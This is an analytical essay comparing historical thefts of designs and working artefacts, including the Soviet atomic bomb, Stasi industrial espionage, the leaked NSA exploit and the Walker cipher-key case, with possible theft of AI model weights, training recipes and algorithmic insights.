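# Stolen blueprints and stolen AI model weights: where the comparison fails

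## What can be stolen from an AI developer, and what makes stolen technology usable

Technology theft means taking a design, method, product or know-how from its developers so that someone else can use it. Governments have long stolen from one another's arsenals, factories and laboratories, and the usual lesson from that history is that a design is worth little to a thief who lacks the skill and industry to build from it. A thief with drawings of a jet engine still needs the alloys, the machine tools and people who know how to run them.

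Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now hold secrets that a government might want, but the comparison with stolen blueprints may hold for some of these assets and fail for others. A developer spends hundreds of millions of dollars to produce a model's weights, a file of numbers that is the working product when run on suitable computers. The methods used to produce that file look much more like the secrets that spies stole in the past. A developer has at least eight assets worth stealing.

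### How developers make a model, and what a thief could take at each step

Leading AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. Each strength is a number called a weight. To use the network, a computer turns the input into numbers, multiplies them by the weights of the first layer, adds up the results, and passes them to the next layer, and so on to the output. The developer trains the network by running examples through it while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors, so nobody sets them by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the work of developing and deploying a model into six stages, from collecting data to updating the product after release.

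Developers start by gathering data, such as text and images, much of it from the public internet. They then remove duplicates, filter out harmful content and adjust the mix of topics. Raw data are a poor target for theft because a rival can often scrape or buy the same material, as the American research organisation RAND noted in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The cleaned and labelled collection is worth more because it took a great deal of human labour to produce, and the rules for cleaning it are a method that could also be stolen.

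Pre-training comes next and gives the model its general abilities. Engineers choose an architecture (the structure of the network before training begins), write the training code, and run billions or trillions of examples through the network. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Compute, meaning chips and the time on them, is the largest barrier. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Pre-training produces a first set of weights. A thief could steal the source code or the training recipe separately from the weights. The recipe is the full set of methods, settings, data choices and code that the developer uses to train the model.

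In post-training, developers then refine those weights for particular uses by training the model further on chosen examples, or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. This stage needs less compute than pre-training but more labour. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when models are used, so the post-training part of a recipe is now more worth stealing.

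Running the finished model is called inference. Customers usually use a system, such as ChatGPT, in which the developer has combined one or more models with filters against harmful content, web access and scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. A thief who takes only the weights gets none of these additions, so the stolen model runs without the filters but may at first do less than the product customers know.

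Developers sell access to their models' outputs, which can also let others copy some of a model's capability. In distillation, somebody trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Because distillation needs an existing teacher, it cannot directly advance the best available capability, but it can spread that capability to people who never had access to the teacher's weights.

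Chip designs and staff know-how don't belong to any single stage. Some developers, including Google, design their own chips. A chip design is a blueprint in the traditional sense, because a thief still needs a factory that can make the chip. Staff use their know-how in everything from choosing data to fixing a failing training run, and a rival can get it by hiring them or getting them to talk.

### Insights, large and small

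An algorithmic insight is smaller than a recipe. It is a single technique or piece of know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build or run. A second RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), sorts these insights into three classes by when a developer applies them.

- Training-time insights change what a developer trains or how. The transformer, the architecture behind most current models, is one. Another is the discovery of scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, its data and its compute, and so let a developer plan an expensive run before paying for it.
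- Post-training insights improve a model that already exists, usually at low cost. The best-known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's preferences between outputs steer further training.
- Inference insights make a trained model faster, cheaper or more capable in use. Quantization, for instance, stores numbers less precisely to save memory, and chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers.

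The definition covers both the idea and its practical implementation, which can differ enormously in size. A prompting trick can be explained in a few sentences of conversation, while a complete training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. The definition excludes weights, raw datasets and whatever is already public knowledge in the field.

The classes differ in what a thief needs to use them. A better way to pre-train is useful only to someone who can pay for pre-training. A post-training method requires a base model, which anyone can download from developers of open-weight models. A prompting or scaffolding technique requires only a model that runs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore warn that small teams, and even individuals, could use cheap techniques of these last kinds to strengthen public models. The lesson about blueprints applies well to training-time insights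 but rather poorly to some of the others.

### Why having the plans may not be enough

Two ideas from outside the study of espionage explain the gap between holding a design and being able to use it.

Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, used that term for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. For example, students who have mastered algebra find calculus easier to grasp, so the same calculus textbook is much more useful to a student who knows algebra than to one who doesn't. Firms build absorptive capacity by doing their own research, by manufacturing, and by sending people for training. A firm that fails to invest in a field early may be unable to enter it later.

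A firm may rely on a "gatekeeper", a person who follows outside work and translates it for colleagues. Cohen and Levinthal held that one gatekeeper is not enough, because the colleagues need background knowledge too. An intelligence service that recruits a single expert to read its stolen files would face the same difficulty. Cohen and Levinthal wrote about firms that learn from public sources, suppliers and customers, but their argument extends naturally to theft, because the need for prior knowledge does not depend on how the information was obtained. If anything, a thief is worse placed than a licensee, who can ask the inventor for help.

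The other idea is tacit knowledge, which the philosopher Michael Polanyi described as things people know but cannot tell. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) gives the example of riding a bicycle, which a person can do perfectly well with no idea, or a wrong idea, of how they keep their balance. Instruction helps, but the learner has to pick up the rest by practice. Polanyi found the same thing in medicine, where a student may learn every symptom from a textbook and still be unable to diagnose until they have worked with patients.

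Discussions of technology transfer often use "tacit knowledge" more loosely, for any skill that people have not written down and that newcomers pick up by practice or from colleagues. But whether a skill could be written down matters a great deal to a thief. If an engineer has never recorded why she chose a certain setting, a rival can find out by hiring her or secretly listening to her conversations. If she can tell from the early readings of a training run that something is going wrong, but cannot explain how, the rival must hire her or practice a good deal. Research can make some of this knowledge explicit. Polanyi allowed that studies of movement can do this for parts of a physical skill, but insisted that the learner must still find the knack of putting the parts together. AI developers do much of their work in code, which leaves a fuller written record than a machinist's manual work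 does, though how much that record omits is an empirical question.

Weights sidestep much of this. Whoever runs a trained model uses the result of its makers' skill without acquiring the skill, much as one can ride a stolen bicycle without knowing how to build one. (One does still have to know how to ride.)

### The contrast under test

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that possessing the weights of a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability reached at the time, gives an adversary "immediate, deployable capability" because the thief can run and adapt the model without further research and development. A stolen insight instead gives what they call a generative advantage. Its new owner can apply it to successive generations of models and adapt it to their own equipment, so some insights may be worth more than any single model. A stolen recipe is valuable only to someone with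 the compute, data and engineering talent to carry it out, though a thief without them might sell it or use it to close one particular gap.

Their example is RLHF. An adversary that obtained its core techniques before researchers published them could have used them to make every large language model it could train markedly more usable, even though the techniques did not include a model to run. The gain would have compounded with each generation.

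This is a reasoned position rather than a finding. The study draws on a workshop and follow-up discussions with 20 experts, but the workshop's three central questions were what counts as an insight, who could steal one and which defences work. They did not cover what a thief could do afterwards, and the researchers expressly declined to assess the impact of particular thefts. Insights and weights also overlap, since weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them. "Immediate" needs qualifying too, because RAND listed two things in its earlier study that a thief of weights must still have. The first is the architecture, which the thief might infer from the structure of the weights. The second is compute for inference, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. That price assumes that somebody already owns the machines, and models that reason at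 length before answering use more compute.

### Four questions

The contrast bundles together several claims that could be true or false separately. It helps to ask four questions of any stolen asset.

Whether the blueprint comparison holds depends on what the thief must supply to use the stolen technology, a question that includes both absorptive capacity and tacit knowledge. If the contrast between weights and recipes holds, a thief with stolen weights needs only a few things, mainly chips to run the model, while a thief with a stolen recipe needs most of what makes up an AI company.

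How soon a stolen asset becomes usable depends on the recipient as well as on the asset. An asset that requires little of its new owner can still take months to set up. A thief with a large research staff and idle chips might put a small insight to use within days.

A stolen asset's shelf life is how long it stays valuable. It ends when something better supersedes the asset or when other people arrive at the same thing independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate, from language models of 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, matching a given model after *t* months takes 2^(−*t*/8) of the original compute, or roughly a third after one year and an eighth after two. The compute that a thief saves by stealing weights therefore shrinks quickly. By contrast, a technique that halves the compute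 for a training run saves that half on every new run until something replaces it or the thief would have found it anyway.

Weights are in some ways easier to guard than a finished product usually is. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, so copying them is comparatively easy to notice, and the developer can keep them on a few servers behind interfaces that never expose the whole file. But a commercial model has to stay online for its customers, which limits how far anyone can isolate it. Insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. Participants in the RAND workshop thought that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call, and the researchers saw no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. RAND has graded defences for both weights and insights into five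 security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker it should stop.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Because their outcomes are known, historical cases show what the recipients of stolen designs still had to work out for themselves and how long that took, which helps answer the first two questions. But historians can study only thefts that were discovered, and most of those concerned physical things, so the cases are better evidence of how thefts succeed or fail than of how often they do.

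Anyone can download an open-weight model and measure directly what it takes to run. This is a good substitute for testing a stolen model, although a published model usually comes with instructions and supporting software, and a stolen one may not.

A stolen recipe is harder to imitate in a test. The closest substitute is a published method. If competent teams follow the written account and still fall short of the original, the account was incomplete. But developers deliberately leave details out of their publications, so a failed attempt alone can't show whether the team lacked a withheld detail or a skill that nobody could have written down.

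Recorded thefts from AI companies show what thieves target and how they get in, so they are mostly evidence about how to guard the technology. The record includes only thefts that somebody noticed and disclosed, and proof that a person copied files is not proof that the files were useful. People who build models and scenarios of theft assume that one has happened and work out the consequences. This can show that a conclusion depends on a particular assumption, such as how much compute the thief owns, but not that the assumption is true.

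Experts can offer judgements on all four questions, and those judgements are probably soundest on defence, where security specialists have long experience of attackers. Outsiders are worst informed about the recipe for a frontier model, which is the asset that most resembles a blueprint. The people who know most about its worth to a rival work for the developers and have reason to keep quiet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes public knowledge of how companies build the most advanced models as limited, partly because the companies are protecting trade secrets.

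## Historical case studies: what the thief of a design still had to supply

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb, a copy of the plutonium bomb that the United States had tested four years earlier. Spies in the wartime Manhattan Project had sent Moscow about 10,000 pages of technical material, including the design. Few blueprint thefts are as well documented, but historians still disagree about how much this one helped.

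### The Soviet atomic bomb

A fission bomb needs a critical mass, enough uranium-235 or plutonium in one place to sustain a chain reaction, and must hold it together until a good part of it has reacted. The simplest way is to fire one piece of uranium-235 into another inside a gun barrel. Plutonium doesn't work in a gun, so the designers at the Los Alamos laboratory surrounded a plutonium core with explosives that crush it from all sides at once, a method called implosion. The critical mass falls with the square of the density, so squeezing a core to twice its density cuts the amount needed to a quarter. But the designers first had to learn how to focus shock waves, and they were unsure that implosion would work until they tested it in New Mexico in July 1945.

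Two physicists at Los Alamos gave the Soviet Union this design: Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee on the British team, and Ted Hall, an American who had offered his services to Moscow at 19. According to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*, Lavrenti Beria, the security chief who ran the Soviet programme, had a detailed plan by October 1945. The plan was especially valuable because it used plutonium, the bomb material the Soviet Union could most easily make. The Western Allies had tried to corner the world's supply of high-quality uranium ore. The Soviet Union's poorer ore was good enough for breeding plutonium in reactors, but extracting enough uranium-235 from it for a gun-type bomb would have taken longer and cost more.

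The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki had proved that implosion worked, but Soviet physicists did not know whether the papers in Moscow described that bomb accurately or whether the FBI had planted them to waste Soviet effort. A full test would have answered this, but it would have used up plutonium that the country had yet to produce, and the programme's leaders had reason to think they would be executed if the first test failed. Matching accounts from two people made a forgery or a copying error much less likely, but Soviet scientists still checked and rechecked the stolen data and adapted it to their own needs.

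Most of the work was industrial. The Soviet Union had to create an entire nuclear industry, as Dennis points out in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article for the CIA's journal. This took four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project, which had no plans to copy but had a richer country behind it. Stalin told Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific head, to ask for whatever he liked, according to a summary of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb by Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). The Independent describes a network that stretched from uranium mines in Eastern Europe to processing plants in Siberia, with a closed city at its centre where Yuli Khariton's team worked on copying the bomb. Spies helped with some of the industrial work by sending plans of the American uranium plant at Oak Ridge, data on methods of separating uranium,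 and a sample of 162 micrograms of uranium-235, but the Soviet Union still had to build its own reactors.

Estimates of the time that espionage saved the Soviet bomb project range from possibly none to three years. Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thought the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence, a saving of two to three years. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov thought the spies had saved one or two years at most, according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). History Today's *Catching Fuchs* gives an estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs's contribution. Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), leaves open whether the Soviets saved any time, because they put so much effort into checking the intelligence, though he grants that they "surely saved much uncertainty".

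These are all guesses about how a Soviet bomb project would have gone without spies. The Central Intelligence Group, the CIA's predecessor, made a forecast in 1946 that serves as a rough check. Three years before investigators identified Fuchs, it said the Soviets might have a bomb some time between 1950 and 1953, a range that includes Holloway's dates. The participants are less reliable witnesses because they had reputations to defend. In the 1990s some former intelligence officers claimed that their information lay behind the Soviet success. The scientists were furious and published secret records to show how much they had worked out for themselves. Khariton, the bomb's chief designer, rejected the officers' claim in *The Khariton version* (1993), written with Smirnov. According to The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB*, a senior official of Russia's foreign intelligence service sided with the physicists,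 even though his service stood to gain from the credit. He said that nobody could simply look at an atomic bomb and copy it. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that Russia declassified a lot of material after he had finished his book, so his estimate predates much of the archive.

Holloway attributes the Soviet Union's success to the strong schools of physics and radiochemistry it already had, whose research before the German invasion had gone a long way towards a chain reaction. Cohen and Levinthal called this absorptive capacity. The need for it limits how many years a theft can save, because a country that can use a stolen design quickly could probably have produced its own before long. A country that could never have produced one may not be able to use the stolen design. But saving even a couple of years can matter. Some historians think Stalin backed North Korea's invasion of the South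 in 1950 partly because he believed his new bomb would keep the Americans out.

### Skill that the documents left out

Building mines and reactors took up much of the four years, so the Soviet case alone can't show how much the copyists also lacked skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, used the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections to argue that skill was crucial. They even claimed that the world could, in a qualified sense, "uninvent" nuclear weapons. If design work stopped and the old designers taught nobody, a later generation would have to do something closer to reinventing the bomb than to copying it.

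The bomb's first designers underestimated the skill involved. MacKenzie and Spinardi recounted in The Independent that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually had several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering tasks the physicists had thought minor.

Dennis builds on this work and gives several cases that help separate the effect of workers' skill from that of industrial plant, though none does so cleanly. Britain had Fuchs himself and others who had worked at Los Alamos, while the Soviet Union had only his papers. Yet British scientists also had trouble copying the American bomb after a 1946 American law cut off cooperation, because a few veterans could not replace a workforce of machinists, chemists and explosives experts. They ended up with a slightly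 different implosion device.

The Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which the United States founded in 1952, is a better test because its designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down. Their first two nuclear tests failed, and one of the explosions did not knock over the tower that held the device. But the laboratory was deliberately trying unfamiliar materials and techniques, which can fail for experienced designers too. Pakistan would be the best test if press reports are correct that China gave it blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. Dennis believes this help did little to speed up the Pakistani bomb, because its makers still had to learn how to build one.

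He concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a weapons programme but doesn't stop it. A state can also buy some of the missing skill. Iran appears to have brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach its engineers how to make fast-acting detonators. Machines may also later replace a rare skill. The polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, at first worked only for a technician with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy equipment that does the job. A stolen training recipe could likewise become easier to use as AI developers write software to do what now takes skill.

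### Copying a battleship and copying a stealth fighter

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that stolen designs are worth less than they used to be because weapons have become much more complex. Many international relations scholars believe in an "advantage of backwardness", meaning that a latecomer can catch up cheaply because the leader has already paid for the research. More recent writers add that global trade and better communications make catching up easier still. Gilli and Gilli think that complexity has grown enough to cancel out these effects.

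In an interview with Gady of *The Diplomat*, they gave two reasons. An imitator now needs a far more advanced industrial and scientific base before it can start copying. Much of the know-how behind a weapon is also tacit, and it is spread across so many people that kidnapping one key engineer would no longer be enough. Stolen drawings may be out of date or may leave out how to produce a material and how to fit the parts together. Small errors can then be disastrous, such as an impurity in a cast turbine blade or a slight variation in the width of a cooling hole. Even if the thief makes every part correctly, the aircraft may still fail, because a flawless part can corrode through an electrochemical reaction with the part next to it.

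The brothers gave further examples in a Washington Post article, *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer* (2019). American air power depends on test ranges and special laboratories, and a foreign rival needs similar facilities to make sense of stolen data. Soviet engineers obtained plans of Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner, but their metallurgy was not good enough to reproduce it. Even the original maker can lose the knowledge needed to make something. When the United States began refurbishing its Trident missile warheads, it could not reproduce a material code-named Fogbank, because the people who had made it in the 1980s had retired or moved on without leaving written records. Making it again took more than ten years and $69 million.

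Theft helps most when the thief has only one or a few problems left to solve. Those can be the expensive ones. Engineers on the F-117, an early American stealth aircraft, estimated that the last 10 percent of the work accounted for 40 percent of the cost. A single stolen production method could therefore be worth a great deal to a country that had already done the rest.

To test the argument, *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* compares two rising powers that tried to match the leading weapon of their day. Before the First World War, Imperial Germany built big-gun battleships comparable to HMS *Dreadnought*, the British ship of 1906, and challenged Britain's naval superiority. China tried to match American stealth fighters with its J-20 and, as of 2019, had not succeeded. The paper uses China because its case should have favored the opposing view, since the country had enormous foreign investment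 and trade and had conducted extensive cyberespionage. Yet China had been working on the relevant type of jet engine since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion in a decade, and its most advanced engine still blew up in ground tests.

The objection the Gillis heard most often, from political scientists, was that a state with enough political will finds a way. They reply that some production techniques take long experience to master, however much a government wants them. They think early twentieth-century Soviet successes owed a lot to the simpler technology of the time, and that the same approach was already failing by the 1970s. Their evidence from China is also disputed. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2019) warned that although the Soviets never matched American military technology, China might. *The frightening advance of China's military capabilities*, an undated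 opinion article in The Spectator, claims that China has since caught up with or overtaken the West.

Even if that claim is right, it doesn't refute the Gillis, because they expect a country to catch up eventually if it builds the industry and gains the experience. A country that copied a first-rate weapon without that industry and experience would be evidence against them. Battleships and stealth fighters are a century apart, and much besides complexity changed in between, so comparing these two cases can't show that complexity made the difference. Their measure is also demanding, since a country may fail to match the best American fighter and still have saved years of work by stealing parts of the design. And their theory covers imitation by any route, including reverse engineering and learning through trade, so it can't be used to measure how much theft itself contributed.

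### East Germany's returns from industrial espionage

Measuring what theft contributed requires data on many thefts. According to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017), scholars had struggled to show much benefit from industrial espionage, and Soviet acquisitions often ended in technical dead ends. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), Glitz and Meyersson found a case in which espionage was beneficial.

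Glitz and Meyersson used a database kept by the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, whose staff logged each item that informants in the West delivered, with its date, source and keywords. An earlier draft of their paper, *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2017), reports that the database holds 189,725 technical items supplied by 2,968 informants from 1968 to 1989. The median informant supplied four items, while one at the East German embassy in Washington supplied 5,344. Glitz and Meyersson matched the most common keywords to 16 industrial sectors and could place 151,627 items in at least one. About 100,000 concerned computers, electronics and office equipment.

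East German companies sent the Stasi wish lists. In November 1986, Wolfgang Biermann of Carl Zeiss Jena, an optics and electronics firm, requested documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. In 1988, informants delivered manufacturing information and at least one such chip. A firm that already made electronics knew what it was missing and could order it. As this case shows, the data cover stolen objects as well as designs, so the results apply to both.

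Glitz and Meyersson measured each sector's total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of capital and labour do not explain. In simplified form, their main equation is

Δ*G* = *ρI* + *ηP* − *θG* + sector effects + year effects

where *G* is the logarithm of West German TFP divided by East German TFP, and Δ*G* is its change over the next three years. *I* is the number of items that arrived over the previous three years for every million euros of East German output. *P* is the difference between the two countries' patent applications relative to output, which stands in for their own research. If espionage worked, *ρ* should be negative, meaning that the gap shrank after more information arrived. The draft put it at −0.049. A sector with one standard deviation more information, or 1.4 items per million euros, therefore saw its gap shrink by about 1.4 × 0.049, or 6.9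 percentage points in logarithmic terms, relative to what it would otherwise have been.

A correlation like this could mislead if the government sent its spies to sectors it already expected to catch up. To address this, Glitz and Meyersson counted only items from informants already in place at the start of the period. Separately, they used the sudden disappearance of some informants as a source of variation that had little to do with a sector's prospects. Both methods gave somewhat larger effects. They also found that the Stasi's information did not predict changes in the gap between West Germany and other developed economies, which had no access to it.

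*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020) estimates that, without espionage, East German productivity relative to West German would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. Spying therefore kept it about 15 percent higher (1 ÷ 0.867 ≈ 1.15), the figure given in the American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020), which also reports returns of roughly 10 billion euros a year. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The paper's 2017 draft estimated that the average productivity gap, which was 189 percent in 1989, would have been 6.3 percentage points wider without espionage. That would imply a fall of about 2 percent in East Germany's relative productivity. Another working version estimated that the gap would have grown by 9.5 percent without espionage.

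The gains came mainly from relatively few high-quality items, and they were larger in sectors already closer to the West German frontier. This fits the Gillis' claim that theft helps most when a country has almost caught up. It also fits Cohen and Levinthal, since East Germany had an industrial base that some observers still ranked in 1989 as the most advanced in the Communist world. Electronics is a partial exception. It was far behind the West, but by the draft's estimate its gap of 416 percent would have been 562 percent without espionage, probably because the Stasi sent it so much more information than any other sector. Even in electronics, theft slowed East Germany's decline relative to the West but left the industry far behind West Germany's.

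Stealing also tended to crowd out East Germany's own research. The historian Kristie Macrakis, who worked from the Stasi's files, judged the programme a failure partly for this reason and partly because the secrecy of espionage clashed with the openness that science needs. Glitz and Meyersson, who used the same archive, agree that the programme harmed research but call it a success. They reached a different verdict because they added up everything it brought in, whereas Macrakis followed particular projects.

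### Thefts missing from the record

The Stasi's database survived only by luck in the upheaval after the Berlin Wall fell. Historians of other thefts usually have to rely on cases in which somebody caught the thief or opened an archive. Hall's case shows how easily a major theft can stay hidden. American codebreakers identified him from Soviet cables, but he did not confess, and the government would not reveal in court that it could read those cables. The public learned what he had done only in 1995. Recipients also hide what they gained. According to The Moscow Times, Soviet authorities maintained throughout the Communist period that their scientists had built the bomb without help from intelligence.

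Successful thefts that nobody detected are missing from the historical record, which would make espionage look less useful than it is. Many failures are probably missing too, and their absence has the opposite effect. If a country steals a design but cannot use it, there is no weapon for anyone to notice and probably no book about the theft. Nobody knows whether more successes or failures are missing, so the known cases cannot show how likely a stolen design is to lead to a working product.

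The sample is also skewed toward famous cases. Historians and political scientists write about atomic bombs and stealth fighters, which are among the hardest things anyone has tried to copy, so the thief had to supply an unusual amount. Hardly anyone writes the history of a stolen improvement to a chemical process, though the Stasi received more than 33,000 items on chemicals alone. Many of these may have needed little more than a competent factory that already made something similar. Studies of copying also leave out, almost by definition, thefts of objects that already worked and didn't have to be rebuilt.

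## Historical cases of stolen things that could be used at once

Thieves were taking things that already worked long before anyone trained an AI model. Unlike a design, which the new owner must still turn into a product, a working artefact can be used even by someone who doesn't understand it. Most working artefacts are hard to copy. A country that steals a fighter aircraft must work out how to build a second one, and so faces all the difficulties of working from a stolen design. A few kinds of artefact are easy to multiply, however. Anyone can copy a computer program, a spy can photograph a list of cipher keys, and rubber trees produce seeds. Thieves have taken all of these, and each time the new owner still had to add something.

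### Hacking tools

On 14 April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that it had obtained from the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service. The tools included an exploit for Microsoft Windows, meaning code that uses a flaw in the software to get into a computer. Finding an unknown flaw and writing code that uses it reliably takes a lot of skill, but somebody who downloads the finished exploit can skip both steps.

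Attackers used the stolen exploit on a large scale within four weeks. On 12 May, WannaCry, a program that locked a computer's files and demanded a ransom, used the exploit to spread to more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office. The White House homeland security adviser, Tom Bossert, blamed North Korea and said the attack had "cost billions", according to Fortune (2017). NotPetya, which followed in June, also used the exploit. The White House attributed it to the Russian military, called it the costliest cyberattack in history and put the damage at billions of dollars. The shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million, and the security firm ESET estimated that 80 percent of the damage was in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian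 military operation* (2018).

These totals are rough. Officials gave them while accusing foreign governments, and press reports put companies' losses from NotPetya at just over $1.2 billion. NotPetya also had other ways to spread, so the stolen exploit did not cause all of its damage.

The stolen exploit gave the attackers a way in, but they had to supply the program that did the harm. In WannaCry, that program was weaker than the exploit. A security researcher found a kill switch in it and activated it on the first evening, but the exploit still worked when it was used again in June. North Korea and Russia already employed skilled hackers, so the case is better evidence of how fast a capable group can use a stolen exploit than of how little skill an amateur would need.

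Microsoft had issued a patch for the flaw in March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. The National Audit Office found that the English health service's digital agency sent hospitals alerts that March and April telling them to install it. Yet every health service organisation that WannaCry infected was still running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows, according to *the National Audit Office investigation into the Wannacry ransomware attack*, an analysis by the law firm Penningtons. The exploit therefore kept working on each computer until the owner installed the patch, and in June, three months after its release, many owners still had not.

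### Cipher keys and the machines they fitted

A cipher machine scrambles a message according to a setting called the key, and only a matching machine with the same key can unscramble it. The United States Navy printed its keys in lists, which operators used to set their machines each day.

In October 1967 John Walker, a Navy communications specialist, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington with the next month's key list for the KL-47 cipher machine. The historian John Prados tells the story in *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (USNI News, 2014). Boris Solomatin, the head of the KGB's Washington station, compared the list's markings and format with NSA papers from another spy, judged it genuine, and paid Walker a few thousand dollars. A key list is also easy to test, because only the right key turns an intercepted message into readable text. Soviet physicists had no such quick check on the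 stolen plans of the atomic bomb.

The test requires a machine, though. Early in January 1968, Walker delivered a key list for the KW-7, a newer model. On 23 January, North Korea captured the American spy ship USS *Pueblo*, which had two KW-7s among its ten cipher machines. According to the NSA's *Cryptographic Damage Assessment* (1969), the crew had 30 to 45 minutes to try to destroy them. They smashed one KW-7 fairly thoroughly. By the time they got to the other, the North Koreans had boarded and the crew could not find an axe or sledgehammer, so they pulled out most of its circuit boards and threw them at a wall. The NSA thought it highly probable that the North Koreans could assemble at least one working KW-7 from what remained.

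The North Koreans also questioned the crew. The NSA concluded that the machines' operators probably told them little of value, because the procedures were simple and the printed instructions explained them clearly. It estimated that the maintenance technicians, who explained how the circuits worked, saved the captors three to six months of analysis, though it believed the North Koreans could eventually have worked out everything the technicians told them from the machines and manuals. Using the stolen machine thus took almost no tacit knowledge, and understanding it took some months of expert work, far less than the Soviet bomb required.

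American officials did not think the loss very serious, because a machine cannot decrypt messages without keys, and they replaced the keys at once. An early assessment, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Possible Damage Resulting from Compromise of Technical or Personnel of the Pueblo*, said that communications would have remained secure even if North Korea had captured the machines and key lists intact. That reasoning was sound as long as nobody was supplying new keys. But the officials did not know about Walker, who went on selling keys to the Soviet Union (Prados and Cheevers, *USS Pueblo*, 2014).

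Historians have strong circumstantial evidence that the *Pueblo*'s equipment reached Moscow, but no proof. Within days of the capture, a North Korean aircraft flew to Moscow with almost 800 pounds of cargo. Prados adds that the KGB sent experts to the port where the ship lay, and that American intelligence detected an enormous fax to Moscow, presumably of the machines' manuals. Crypto Museum, a website on the history of cipher machines, says only that it seems logical to assume North Korea handed over the KW-7. It also reports that Oleg Kalugin, the KGB officer who first managed Walker, suggested North Korea may have seized the ship because the Soviets wanted to study the machines described in Walker's documents. But American agencies judged at the time that North Korea had apparently acted independently.

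The Soviet Union didn't depend entirely on the ship. The KGB gave Walker a device that could read the wiring of the KL-47's rotors, the wheels that did the scrambling, which provided another way to reproduce that machine. According to Station HYPO, a blog on naval codebreaking, the NSA modified the KW-7 after the seizure instead of replacing it, and Walker sold the Soviets the new technical manual. Without the manual, a captured KW-7 would have become out of date.

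Anyone with the keys and a machine still had to intercept the messages. The NSA thought North Korea could not collect American naval traffic on the necessary scale but knew that the Soviet Union was already doing so. Recorded traffic also gave old keys some value. The *Pueblo* was carrying key lists for November and December 1967 that its crew should already have destroyed. Anyone with recordings from those months could use the lists to read the messages, because new keys protected only what the Navy sent afterwards.

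A KGB defector, Vitaly Yurchenko, told the FBI in 1985 that Walker's material had let the Soviets decipher more than a million messages. Yurchenko knew about the case only because the KGB had asked him to investigate how the Americans caught Walker. Smith (1997), in *Ultra and the Walker Case*, thought the number vulnerable to deciphering was probably much higher, but that many messages were months old by the time anyone read them. Walker made only about two deliveries a year. He later claimed to have supplied mostly old key lists, which few commentators probably believe. Smith, a Navy captain, thought the worst damage came from what the Soviet Navy learned from the messages about its own inferiority and the direction of American weapons development.

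Smith also describes codebreakers who had a machine but not a steady supply of keys. In August 1939, Poland gave Britain an Enigma, the main German military cipher machine, with instructions for breaking the German army's and air force's keys. Britain did not begin to get valuable intelligence from the German navy's operational messages until the spring of 1941, with the help of captured key settings. Walker spared the Soviets most of that work, but because the US Navy kept changing its keys, he and his recruits had to keep stealing new ones, which they did for 17 years.

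### Rubber seeds and tea plants

In the 1870s the best rubber came from the Pará rubber tree of the Brazilian Amazon, and the British government wanted to grow it in its Asian colonies. According to Oxford University Herbaria, the government had no seeds and did not understand the tree's biology or know how to extract the rubber. An attempt in 1873 failed. AgWeb's *Seed Wars*, a farming trade press article, says that Charles Farris smuggled out 2,000 seeds inside two stuffed crocodiles, but only 12 germinated and all the seedlings died.

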